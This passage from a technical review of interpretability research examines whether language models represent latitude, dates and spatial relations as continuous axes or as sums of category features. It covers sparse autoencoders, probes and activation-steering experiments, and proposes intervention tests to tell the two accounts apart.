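The group may have no more features than the manifold has dimensions in activation space, which would be six for the character-count curve. The same features are then active at every point, and only their strengths change. Otherwise, the autoencoder tiles the manifold with local features, in one of two ways:

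| Outcome | What a latitude curve in six dimensions would become | Features active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About six features that respond to places at every latitude | All of them |
| Shattering | Many features, each for one short band of latitude | Hardly any |
| Dilution | Many features in overlapping groups, with several for each band | Some pairs often, others never |

An autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately in all three cases, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the learned features match parts of the model.

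Bhalla and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known structure. They made 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed each manifold at random in a 128-dimensional space and made every data point by adding points from four of them. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million of these sums, varying $k$ from 3 to 25.

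The dictionary captured the manifolds best when $k$ was near 4. With a smaller $k$, unrelated manifolds shared features. With a larger $k$, many redundant features were active at each point and none corresponded clearly to a part of the shape. The data had the same structure throughout, so the researchers' choice of $k$ determined whether the dictionary showed a compact group or many local features.

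### Years, days and colours in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of about 33,000 or 66,000 features. They then tested the autoencoders on prompts about quantities such as temperatures, ages, colours, days and years. None of the five types captured the manifolds for these quantities compactly. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's dimension, which places the autoencoders in the dilution regime.

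Most of the dictionaries represented years in two parts. Some features were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Tokenization may explain this, because Llama 3 splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7".

A code of this kind could give a probe perfect readings without an axis. Twenty yes/no features for decades and ten for final digits would cover 200 years, and a probe could weight "1980s" by 1980 and "ends in 7" by 7 to get 1987. Decade features alone can't order the years within a decade, but adding a second set of yes/no features that cuts across the first makes this possible. The result doesn't apply directly to years of death, since a name such as "Isaac Newton" contains no digits.

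Days of the week show the autoencoder's effect more directly. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space around the circle of days and recorded the feature that responded most strongly to each. All the autoencoders had features for particular days, but the borders between these features differed. Autoencoders that kept the $k$ strongest features divided the space by angle, while those that penalised the features' total strength divided it with straight cuts. These differences came from the autoencoders, since the activations were the same for all of them.

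A comparison of whole dictionaries supports the same conclusion. Feature directions from different autoencoders matched poorly, and so did feature strengths on random text. On points from a single manifold, however, the feature strengths showed very similar structure across autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the geometry remains stable while the individual features vary.

Their list of shapes also includes geography, which they describe as a "hierarchical tree", while temperatures and ages form lines. The tree may not be evidence for nested categories. Their prompts gave a pair of coordinates and stopped where the country's name should follow, so the last activation may mostly reflect the country the model was about to name.

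### Regrouping the features

If an autoencoder has split a curve into many features, a researcher has to find which ones belong together. Feature directions are a poor guide, because tiles that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of which features are active together. They set $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised for interacting magnets:

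$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, given the states of the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same group.

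On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. In Llama, the method separated the features for days, colours and temperature, while the cosines between feature directions failed to separate them, although this comparison used only three features for each concept. A search without labels recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group of features for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text, which Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for.

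This method would have trouble distinguishing the tiles of a latitude curve from a set of unrelated country features. A town has only one latitude and is in only one country, so the features in either group exclude each other, and their couplings would be strongly negative. Grouping by co-activation would find a family of features without showing whether they lie on a curve. It would be more informative to find that neighbouring features exclude each other less than distant ones do, since the tiles of a curve overlap at their edges.

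### Why splitting a curve can pay

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a toy experiment to show why training can favour tiling. The data were points on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder's loss included a penalty proportional to the total strength of its active features. Four features, pointing north, south, east and west, are enough to rebuild every point, but the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features increased to several dozen.

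A short calculation shows where the saving comes from. With four features, a point to the north-east needs a strength of 0.71 from "north" and 0.71 from "east", a total of 1.41. A feature that points north-east can rebuild it with a strength of 1. If $n$ features are evenly spaced around the circle and the autoencoder rebuilds every point exactly, the average total is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

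which is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The extra features add no information about the circle. They only let the autoencoder describe each point more cheaply.

Training similarly favors local features in autoencoders that allow exactly $k$ active features per token. Capturing a six-dimensional curve as a whole would use about six of those $k$ features, while covering it with local features might use only two or three and leave the rest for other properties of the text.

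On a straight axis, by contrast, one feature can point north and another south. Splitting either into shorter ranges wouldn't reduce the penalty, at least if the penalty is on total feature strength. Local features in a dictionary are therefore some evidence against a single latitude axis. They are much weaker evidence that the model has discrete parts, because an autoencoder can also produce them from a smooth curve.

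How far tiling goes in practice is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues worried that a few common curves could take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct features of the data, because nearly all the rest went to a single manifold. But when they let the points on their toy shapes vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, tiling stopped at about two features per dimension.

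The encoder may explain this limit. It switches a feature on when one weighted sum passes a fixed threshold, and a point twice as far out but 60° away from the feature's direction gives the same sum as a point directly on it. The encoder therefore can't confine the feature to a short stretch of the circle when points vary in distance from the center. Real features often vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against runaway tiling. They did not establish what happens in real autoencoders.

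The character-count features favour the more reassuring answer, because Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the line into very similar ranges rather than ever finer ones. However, they saw some splitting by line width. Three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, with one more active on long lines and another more active near the end of a line.

### Features that survive a change of dictionary

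Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for discrete features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large set. If so, an autoencoder too small to learn all of them should learn the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should keep these and add rarer ones.

They tested this on two models that convert a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

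Larger dictionaries also recovered both broad and narrow categories better. In a hierarchy built from cities and in two others, features matched the labelled categories best, on average, at the two largest dictionary sizes. This is consistent with features being nested yes/no indicators. But Peng and colleagues searched for the feature that best matched each label, and this method can't distinguish a feature that represents a category from a tile that covers the same places.

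Their results are hard to reconcile with the view that individual features are mostly accidents of training. Part of the disagreement may arise because Peng and colleagues varied the size of one type of autoencoder and the text it was trained on, whereas Bhalla and colleagues compared several types. A feature could appear in autoencoders of different sizes and still depend on the type.

Stability also doesn't show that a feature is discrete, since the ten character-count features were stable and together formed a curve. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with as few active features. The proof requires the features to occur in every combination. Features that tile a curve don't meet this condition, because a line can't be 20 and 120 characters long at once. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out other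 ways to divide the curve.

Features for an ordered quantity don't always tile it neatly. In Bassi and Tomar's study, linear probes could partly predict the size of a number, with an $R^2$ of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples, but the dictionary features for it had no sensible order. The features for bracket depth were tidier, yet a probe that was at least 99% accurate on its training tokens was right for only 53 to 57% of new ones. So how neatly features tile a quantity doesn't always match how well a probe for it generalises.

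### Wales and southern Italy

There is little evidence from dictionary learning on real places. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, recorded Mistral-7B's activations for about 20,000 places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states. They trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer's activations, then tested whether nearby places had similar feature strengths.

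One feature was active for Wales, another for the whole of southern Italy, a third for both north-east Italy and north-west England, and a fourth for large cities. The Wales feature is unsurprising, because every Welsh prompt included the word "Wales". The Italian prompts named the province, such as Naples or Bari, but never "southern Italy", so the autoencoder had grouped provinces that were named individually.

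Only 67 of the features had a clear spatial pattern, but 99.53% of the features were never active for any place. The 67 therefore make up more than two fifths of the about 150 active features, which weakens the case for what De Sabbata and colleagues suggest, that geographical information may be sparse and diffuse. An autoencoder that leaves nearly all its dictionary unused is also a poor guide to the model's own features, as they acknowledge when they call for a better decomposition.

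The southern Italy feature could be a regional category or a tile on a two-dimensional map, but it isn't a tile on a curve for latitude alone. Naples and New York City are both close to 41° north, so a feature that covered a band of latitude would respond to both, but this one had low values across the US states.

Some entries of the activation also changed gradually from northern to southern Italy. A smooth sheet would produce this gradient, but so would a separate value for each of about a hundred provinces, if neighbouring provinces had similar values. A researcher could distinguish the two by repeating the experiment with bare place names and checking whether a feature's strength drops at a region's border or fades gradually across it.

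## Interventions that separate an axis from a sum of categories

A dictionary feature for southern Italy and a probe that reads latitude both describe what an activation contains, but neither shows that the model's later layers use that information. In the extreme case of the fixed word vectors that Barenholtz tested, a probe can read rough coordinates even though there are no later layers to use them.

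To find out what a model uses, researchers change an activation partway through the computation and record how the output changes. The results are easy to misread, because a direction that a probe reads well can have little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write the effect of a small push $v$ on the probability $P$ of a concept as a product of three factors:

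$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Here $p$ is the list of the model's next-token probabilities, which weight the standard deviations and the correlation. The list $r$ has a 1 for tokens that express the concept and a 0 for all others. The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into changes in the tokens' scores, or logits.

- **Capacity**, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, measures how strongly the push affects the output at all.
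- **Responsiveness**, $\sigma_p(r)$, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. It is 0.5 for a concept with a probability of one half and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.0001, so a model that is almost certain a town is in France will barely respond to a small push towards Norway.
- **Alignment**, the correlation, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours other tokens.

Across four open models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Poor alignment could make a push suppress the concept it was meant to strengthen. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, and these directions changed with the context. Pushes along linear probes had only 38% more capacity than random pushes of the same length. If a push along a latitude probe changes nothing, the model may still have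 a latitude axis that the probe's direction doesn't match or that later layers don't use for that prompt.

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and infer a latitude axis that the model doesn't have. Pushing along a latitude probe built from country features changes those features, which can shift the output towards northern countries even without such an axis.

### Pushing France north

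The test in this subsection is a derivation. Nobody appears to have published the experiment for countries.

Suppose a French town's activation contains the France direction with strength $\kappa$, and the country directions are perpendicular. The prompt asks for the town's country. Later layers score each country by the inner product of its direction with the activation, and the model outputs the country with the highest score. A researcher adds $\alpha$ times the latitude probe, $w = \sum_c \mathrm{lat}_c u_c$. The score of country $c$ becomes

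$$s_c = \langle u_c,\; \kappa u_{\text{France}} + \alpha w\rangle = \kappa\,[c = \text{France}] + \alpha\,\mathrm{lat}_c ,$$

where the bracket is 1 for France and 0 for every other country. Among the other countries, the northernmost has the highest score for any positive $\alpha$. It overtakes France when $\alpha$ times the difference in their latitudes exceeds $\kappa$.

The six countries in this example are Kenya at 0°, Egypt at 27°, France at 46°, Germany at 51°, Denmark at 56° and Norway at 65°. With $\kappa = 1$, Norway overtakes France at $\alpha = 1/19$, or about 0.053. Germany would not overtake France until $\alpha = 0.2$, when Norway is already far ahead. The answer therefore jumps from France to Norway, skipping Germany and Denmark. A push south moves it from France to Kenya without passing through Egypt.

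Now suppose the activation stores a position $x$ on a latitude axis, and later layers choose the country whose latitude is closest to $x$. They can do this with scores that are linear in $x$:

$$s_c = x\,\mathrm{lat}_c - \tfrac12 \mathrm{lat}_c^2 = \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 (x-\mathrm{lat}_c)^2 .$$

A push of $\alpha$ moves $x$ from 46 to $46+\alpha$. The answer changes to Germany when $x$ reaches 48.5°, to Denmark at 53.5° and to Norway at 60.5°.

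The push has the same effect on the scores whether the model has an axis or unrelated country features, raising Norway's score relative to France's by $19\alpha$. A researcher who reports only that northern countries gained and southern ones lost has therefore not distinguished the two. The scores differ before the push. With an axis, Germany starts closer behind France than Norway does, while with unrelated features every other country starts equally far behind France.

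The same calculation works for the other codes if later layers select the country whose stored vector is closest to the activation. The table shows how far each country's score starts behind France's. The units differ between codes, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

| Code | Germany | Denmark | Norway | Answers as the push grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single axis | 12.5 | 50 | 180.5 | France, Germany, Denmark, Norway |
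| Unrelated indicators | 1 | 1 | 1 | France, Norway |
| Thresholds one degree apart | 2.5 | 5 | 9.5 | France, Norway |
| Curve with exponential similarity, $\sigma = 20°$ | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | France, Norway |
| Smooth curve, $\ell = 20°$ | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.36 | France, Germany, Denmark, Norway |

The answer passes through the countries in between only if the scores fall more and more steeply with distance from France. If it does, that rules out unrelated country features but not a smooth curve. A jump is weaker evidence, because thresholds and the exponential curve also produce one, even though they store the order of the countries.

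The size of the push needed to change the answer is a sharper test. Adding $\alpha w$ to an activation made of country features raises the probe's reading by $\alpha\sum_c \mathrm{lat}_c^2$, which is $12{,}807\,\alpha$ for the six countries. By the time the answer changes from France to Norway, the probe reads 720°. With 200 countries at typical latitudes of 30°, it would read about 9,500°, and a push that moved the reading from France's 46° to Norway's 65° would close only 0.2% of the gap between the two features. If the model instead represents latitude as an axis, the answer changes as soon as the reading passes the midpoint between France and Germany.

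All this assumes that the country directions are perpendicular and equally strong, that later layers respond to them linearly, and that the model has no other source of information about the country, such as an earlier token. Real networks also rescale activations, and a push to 9,500° would take the activation far outside the range that occurs in training. With a ridge penalty, the winning country would be the one with the largest fitted weight, which need not be the northernmost. Researchers can look up that weight before the experiment, so the prediction is still definite.

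### Moving a place within its country

Country names can't show whether a model stores positions within a country, so a second design would keep the country fixed and change the latitude. A researcher could take the activation for a town near Oslo, shift it north along the probe's latitude direction, and ask the model whether the town is north or south of Trondheim, which lies at 63.4°.

The push should follow the direction of a probe trained only on latitude differences within countries other than Norway. If the model has a shared latitude axis, raising the probe's reading by more than about 3.5° should change the model's answer from south of Trondheim to north of it, while the model still places the town in Norway. If the model has only country or regional features, the push should not move the town past Trondheim.

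A well-known town would be a poor choice, since the model may recover its location from the name in earlier tokens. The researcher would also need to push the activation equally far in random directions, to check that the answer didn't change just because the activation was damaged.

### Teaching a model an invented place

A third design uses an invented town that appears in no text. A researcher fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the town's distances to some known cities, then asks it about the town's distances to other cities, its country or its climate. Distances to three suitably placed cities are enough to fix a point on the globe. If the model represents positions, fine-tuning could give the new name a position, and the other answers would follow from it.

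If the model had only country features, fine-tuning could mark an invented town as Norwegian, but the model would have to give the same distances for any two Norwegian towns. Invented towns at the latitudes of Oslo and Tromsø should differ by about 1,080 km in their distance from a city due south. The test cities should come from countries absent from the fine-tuning data, since a model could memorise the distances it was trained on and produce similar ones for neighbouring cities.

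*Connecting the Dots* (2024) ran an experiment close to this one. It gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and trained language models on the distances and compass directions from each to known cities at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. A model could not get these distances from features for country membership alone. But all five cities are famous, and a model that had memorised many distances between such cities could recognise Paris without having an internal map. Testing an invented town would rule out this explanation, because the model could not have memorised its distances beforehand.

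A failure in this design would be hard to interpret, as Park found with his small transformer. He taught it the invented cities of Atlantis through one kind of geometry problem at a time, using 100,000 examples, and then tested it on all seven kinds. After training on distance problems, the model could use the new cities only in those problems, but after training on angle problems, it improved on every kind. A probe could recover a good world map from the model before this fine-tuning, so the failure after distance training doesn't show that the model had no map. Unrelated features for regions would not explain the transfer from angle problems, because the original data had no cities in Atlantis's part of the ocean.

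In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using descriptions extracted from Airbnb listings, and tested them on whole regions left out of the training data. They gave the location in several forms, including a grid-cell number, a geohash (a code whose first characters identify a large cell and whose later ones identify smaller cells inside it), written coordinates, and a list of 144 numbers that varies continuously with position.

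The scores below are for GPT-OSS, a model with 20 billion parameters. They measure how similar the generated descriptions are to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Form of the location | Los Angeles, trained places | Los Angeles, new regions | London, trained places | London, new regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell | 0.513 | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.508 |
| Geohash | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.535 |
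| Written coordinates | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.552 |
| Continuous numbers | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.573 | 0.561 |

Copying descriptions from the four nearest training places scored 0.521 in the new regions of Los Angeles and 0.531 in those of London. Grid cells, which are unrelated categories, did worse than copying, while geohashes, which are nested categories, did slightly better. A sum of unrelated categories would therefore not have produced the generalisation, though nested categories would have produced much of it. Continuous numbers scored 0.02 higher than written coordinates in Los Angeles and less than 0.01 higher in London. For the other two models, the gains were below 0.01 in both cities.

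The experiment shows how well models can use a position that researchers give them, but not how they store the position of a place they know only by name. Chu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations.

### Space and time neurons

The earliest interventions on the 2023 map targeted single neurons. A neuron in these models takes a weighted sum of the activation, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to the result. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. They found some that tracked the location or date of entities across every entity type in their datasets.

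Because nobody trained these neurons on coordinates, they are important evidence against the idea that only the probe learns the geometry. A space neuron could still be computing a weighted sum of country features, with larger weights for more northern countries. But the model itself would have learned those weights, and so would have learned something about where the countries lie.

Selection weakens the argument, especially for time. Llama-2-7b has about 350,000 neurons. The time neuron that Gurnee and Tegmark studied most closely, L19.3610, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, which cover seven decades. If each neuron summed seven unrelated decade features with random weights, about one in 50 would have a correlation at least that high. Latitude is much harder to match by chance. With 200 equally common countries, the best of 350,000 random neurons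 would have a correlation of only about 0.3.

To test whether L19.3610 affects the output, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7b prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", so that the next digit would name the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation on every token, trying a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone could change the predicted digit for all three works. They compared the neuron with nine arbitrary neurons from the same layer.

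A sum of decade features could produce this result, because the neuron's output vector could raise the scores of some decades more than others. The order in which the predicted decades change is more informative. If the decade features were unrelated and the neuron's effect on their scores grew steadily with the date, the prediction would jump straight to the latest decade, whereas with an axis it would pass through the decades in between.

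They also set single neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. For the space neuron L20.7573, all ten were about climate, and in seven of them the next token was a code for a tropical climate. In the worst case, the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its former value. For another space neuron, L20.7423, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten contexts, including a sentence about Mount Etna.

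Yes/no features for "has a tropical climate" and "is in Europe" would explain these results at least as naturally as a coordinate would. But the lists contain only the most affected contexts, so a neuron that also had smaller, graded effects elsewhere would produce the same lists.

### From Tokyo to Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, pushed whole activations towards chosen coordinates. They used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities. They then changed a city's activation $h$ in small steps along the gradient of the probe's error $L$:

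$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}.$$

With a linear probe and squared error, each step is a combination of the probe's latitude and longitude directions. Subtracting the gradient moves the predicted coordinates closer to the target, and adding it moves them farther from it.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. Its accuracy rose as they pushed activations towards the correct coordinates and fell as they pushed them away, while random pushes changed nothing. They then pushed Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the predicted country didn't change.

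Chen and colleagues took the shift in scores as evidence that the model uses latitude and longitude. A sum of country features would produce the same shift, because under either code a push along the probe raises each country's score according to its coordinates. The answer stayed the same, which fits country features better. With 100 perpendicular country features, typical latitudes of 30° and typical longitudes of 70°, moving the probe's reading from Tokyo to Buenos Aires would close only about 14% of the gap between Japan and Argentina. If the classifier had relied on two coordinate axes alone, the push should have changed its answer to Argentina. The classifier may also have used both coordinate axes and country features, or the push may have missed part of the model's code, since nonlinear probes predicted the coordinates better than linear ones in both models.

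In another experiment, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence stating a city's country. Pushing the activation towards the correct coordinates for 80 steps raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while pushing it away for as many steps lowered accuracy by almost 50 points, to nearly zero. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this experiment as a test of whether a match between activations and the world matters to a model's performance, and notes that the improvement was much smaller than the decline.

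Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance. The method could also explain the result, because steps towards the target shrink with the error while steps away from it grow, so the harmful push can become much larger. A large enough push would damage the prediction whatever code the model uses, and this experiment did not include the random pushes that served as a control for the classifier. The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on the activation Chen and colleagues changed, but not that it depends on a coordinate.

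### Karl Popper's year of birth

In the published experiment closest to the France test, Heinzerling and Inui (2024, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*) asked Llama-2-13b for the birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes of well-known people and places. For each property, they used 1,000 entities to find directions in the activations that predicted the model's answer, true or not. Seven directions were enough to predict the birth years the model gave with an $R^2$ of 0.91.

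They then pushed the activations of 100 other entities along one direction at a time, in 80 steps covering the range found in real activations. For the question of when Karl Popper was born, pushes of increasing size along one of the birth-year directions changed the answer as follows:

$$1902 \to 1929 \to 1957 \to 1964 \to 1968 \to 2012 .$$

If the decade features were unrelated, the answer would have jumped straight to the latest decade, and only after a push far beyond the normal range. This example is therefore evidence that the model's code for dates has some order, but it doesn't require a continuous axis. The answer could also pass through the same years if neighbouring decades had similar features, or if the model added up era features to get a year, as a probe does.

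Other directions gave less orderly results. Pushing along the one that best predicted birth years moved the answer forwards to 1929, 1932 and 1941, but pushing the other way gave 1887, 1882, 1883, 1619, 1888 and 1815. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the answer rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that such numbers may be common in the training text. Unrelated size categories would also produce leaps towards the top of the scale.

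Their main score, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the answer, hides this difference. It averaged 0.84 for birth years, 0.65 for populations and 0.55 for longitudes. An answer that stayed at one year for the first 40 of the 80 steps, then jumped to a later year and stayed there, would score 0.87. High averages show that the answers moved in the right direction, but not that they passed through the values in between.

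The pushes also affected unrelated questions. A push along a birth-year direction changed the answer for the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But across all properties, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.58 for the others. They suggest that some directions encode small and large numbers in general. A direction that raises a latitude answer might therefore mean "a larger number" rather than "further north". Asking the model for the country instead of the number of degrees would help distinguish the two.

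### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied the relative positions of objects in short texts, such as a cup above a table. They trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to recognise six relations. They then built a steering direction for each relation, asked the model where the object was, and added the direction to the activation just before the model answered.

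| Relation added | Answers matching it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3%. Six yes/no features, one for each relation, would produce the same result, because each push switches on the category that the researchers then look for in the answer. The experiment involved no distances, so it can't show whether the model represents a cup one metre above a table differently from a cup two metres above it.

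Other results in the paper show more structure than six unrelated features would have. Three components captured nearly all the variance among the six probe directions, whereas six unrelated directions of equal length would need five. Within those components, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" had a cosine of 0.99 with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right", but the cosine was only 0.39 in the full activation. Adding a yes/no feature for "above" to one for "right" would also produce a close match. A graded test would add half of a direction and check whether the model describes a smaller displacement.

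### A compass and a teleport

The model trained on routes through Manhattan gives the clearest evidence that a model uses spatial information. Beckmann and colleagues found what they call a goal compass, a part of the activation that encodes the direction from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. They sorted training examples into 16 groups by the bearing $\theta_b$ of the destination, found the average activation $\mu_b$ for each group, and combined the averages into two directions:

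$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b .$$

Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel that way, with a median error of 18.1° over up to 12 moves. This would also have worked if the model had sixteen unrelated bearing features, summed like the country features but arranged in a circle. If the $\mu_b$ are perpendicular and of equal length, a push towards bearing $\varphi$ adds $\cos(\varphi-\theta_b)$ times each one, so the feature closest to $\varphi$ gains the most.

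Removing the compass, the plane spanned by $v_{\cos}$ and $v_{\sin}$, is a better test. If the model stored bearing as 16 unrelated features, this plane would contain only one eighth of each feature's squared length. The feature for the true bearing would keep 87.5% of its strength after the removal, and the taxi should still reach its goal. But for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut the share of trips that reached the goal from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane left it at 94%. At least 99.5% of moves remained legal without the compass, so the model could still follow streets.

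The model therefore keeps most of the bearing information it uses in one plane, which 16 unrelated features would not explain. A few coarse categories still might, because two features, one for north or south and one for east or west, would also lie in a plane. If bearings were evenly spread, knowing only the quadrant would give a median error of 22.5°, not much worse than the 18.1° Beckmann and colleagues got when they read the bearing from the compass.

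Their other main intervention changed the taxi's position. They subtracted the direction for its current intersection $X$ and added the direction for another intersection $T$:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X .$$

They chose pairs of intersections one move from the same destination, so that the correct next move depended on which of the two the taxi was at. After the edit, the model made the move that was correct from $T$ in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with random intersection directions. A sum of categories would produce this result, since the edit switches one category off and another on, as replacing one average character count with another did in Claude.

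Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses the latitude and longitude that a regression can read from the intersection directions. The France test would be practical here, because the possible answers are thousands of known intersections. A researcher would push the activation along the latitude readout and check which intersection's legal moves the model then favours. If the model has a latitude axis, it should favour moves that are legal a block or two further uptown. If it has unrelated intersection features instead, a strong enough push should make it favour the moves that are legal at the northern tip of the map.
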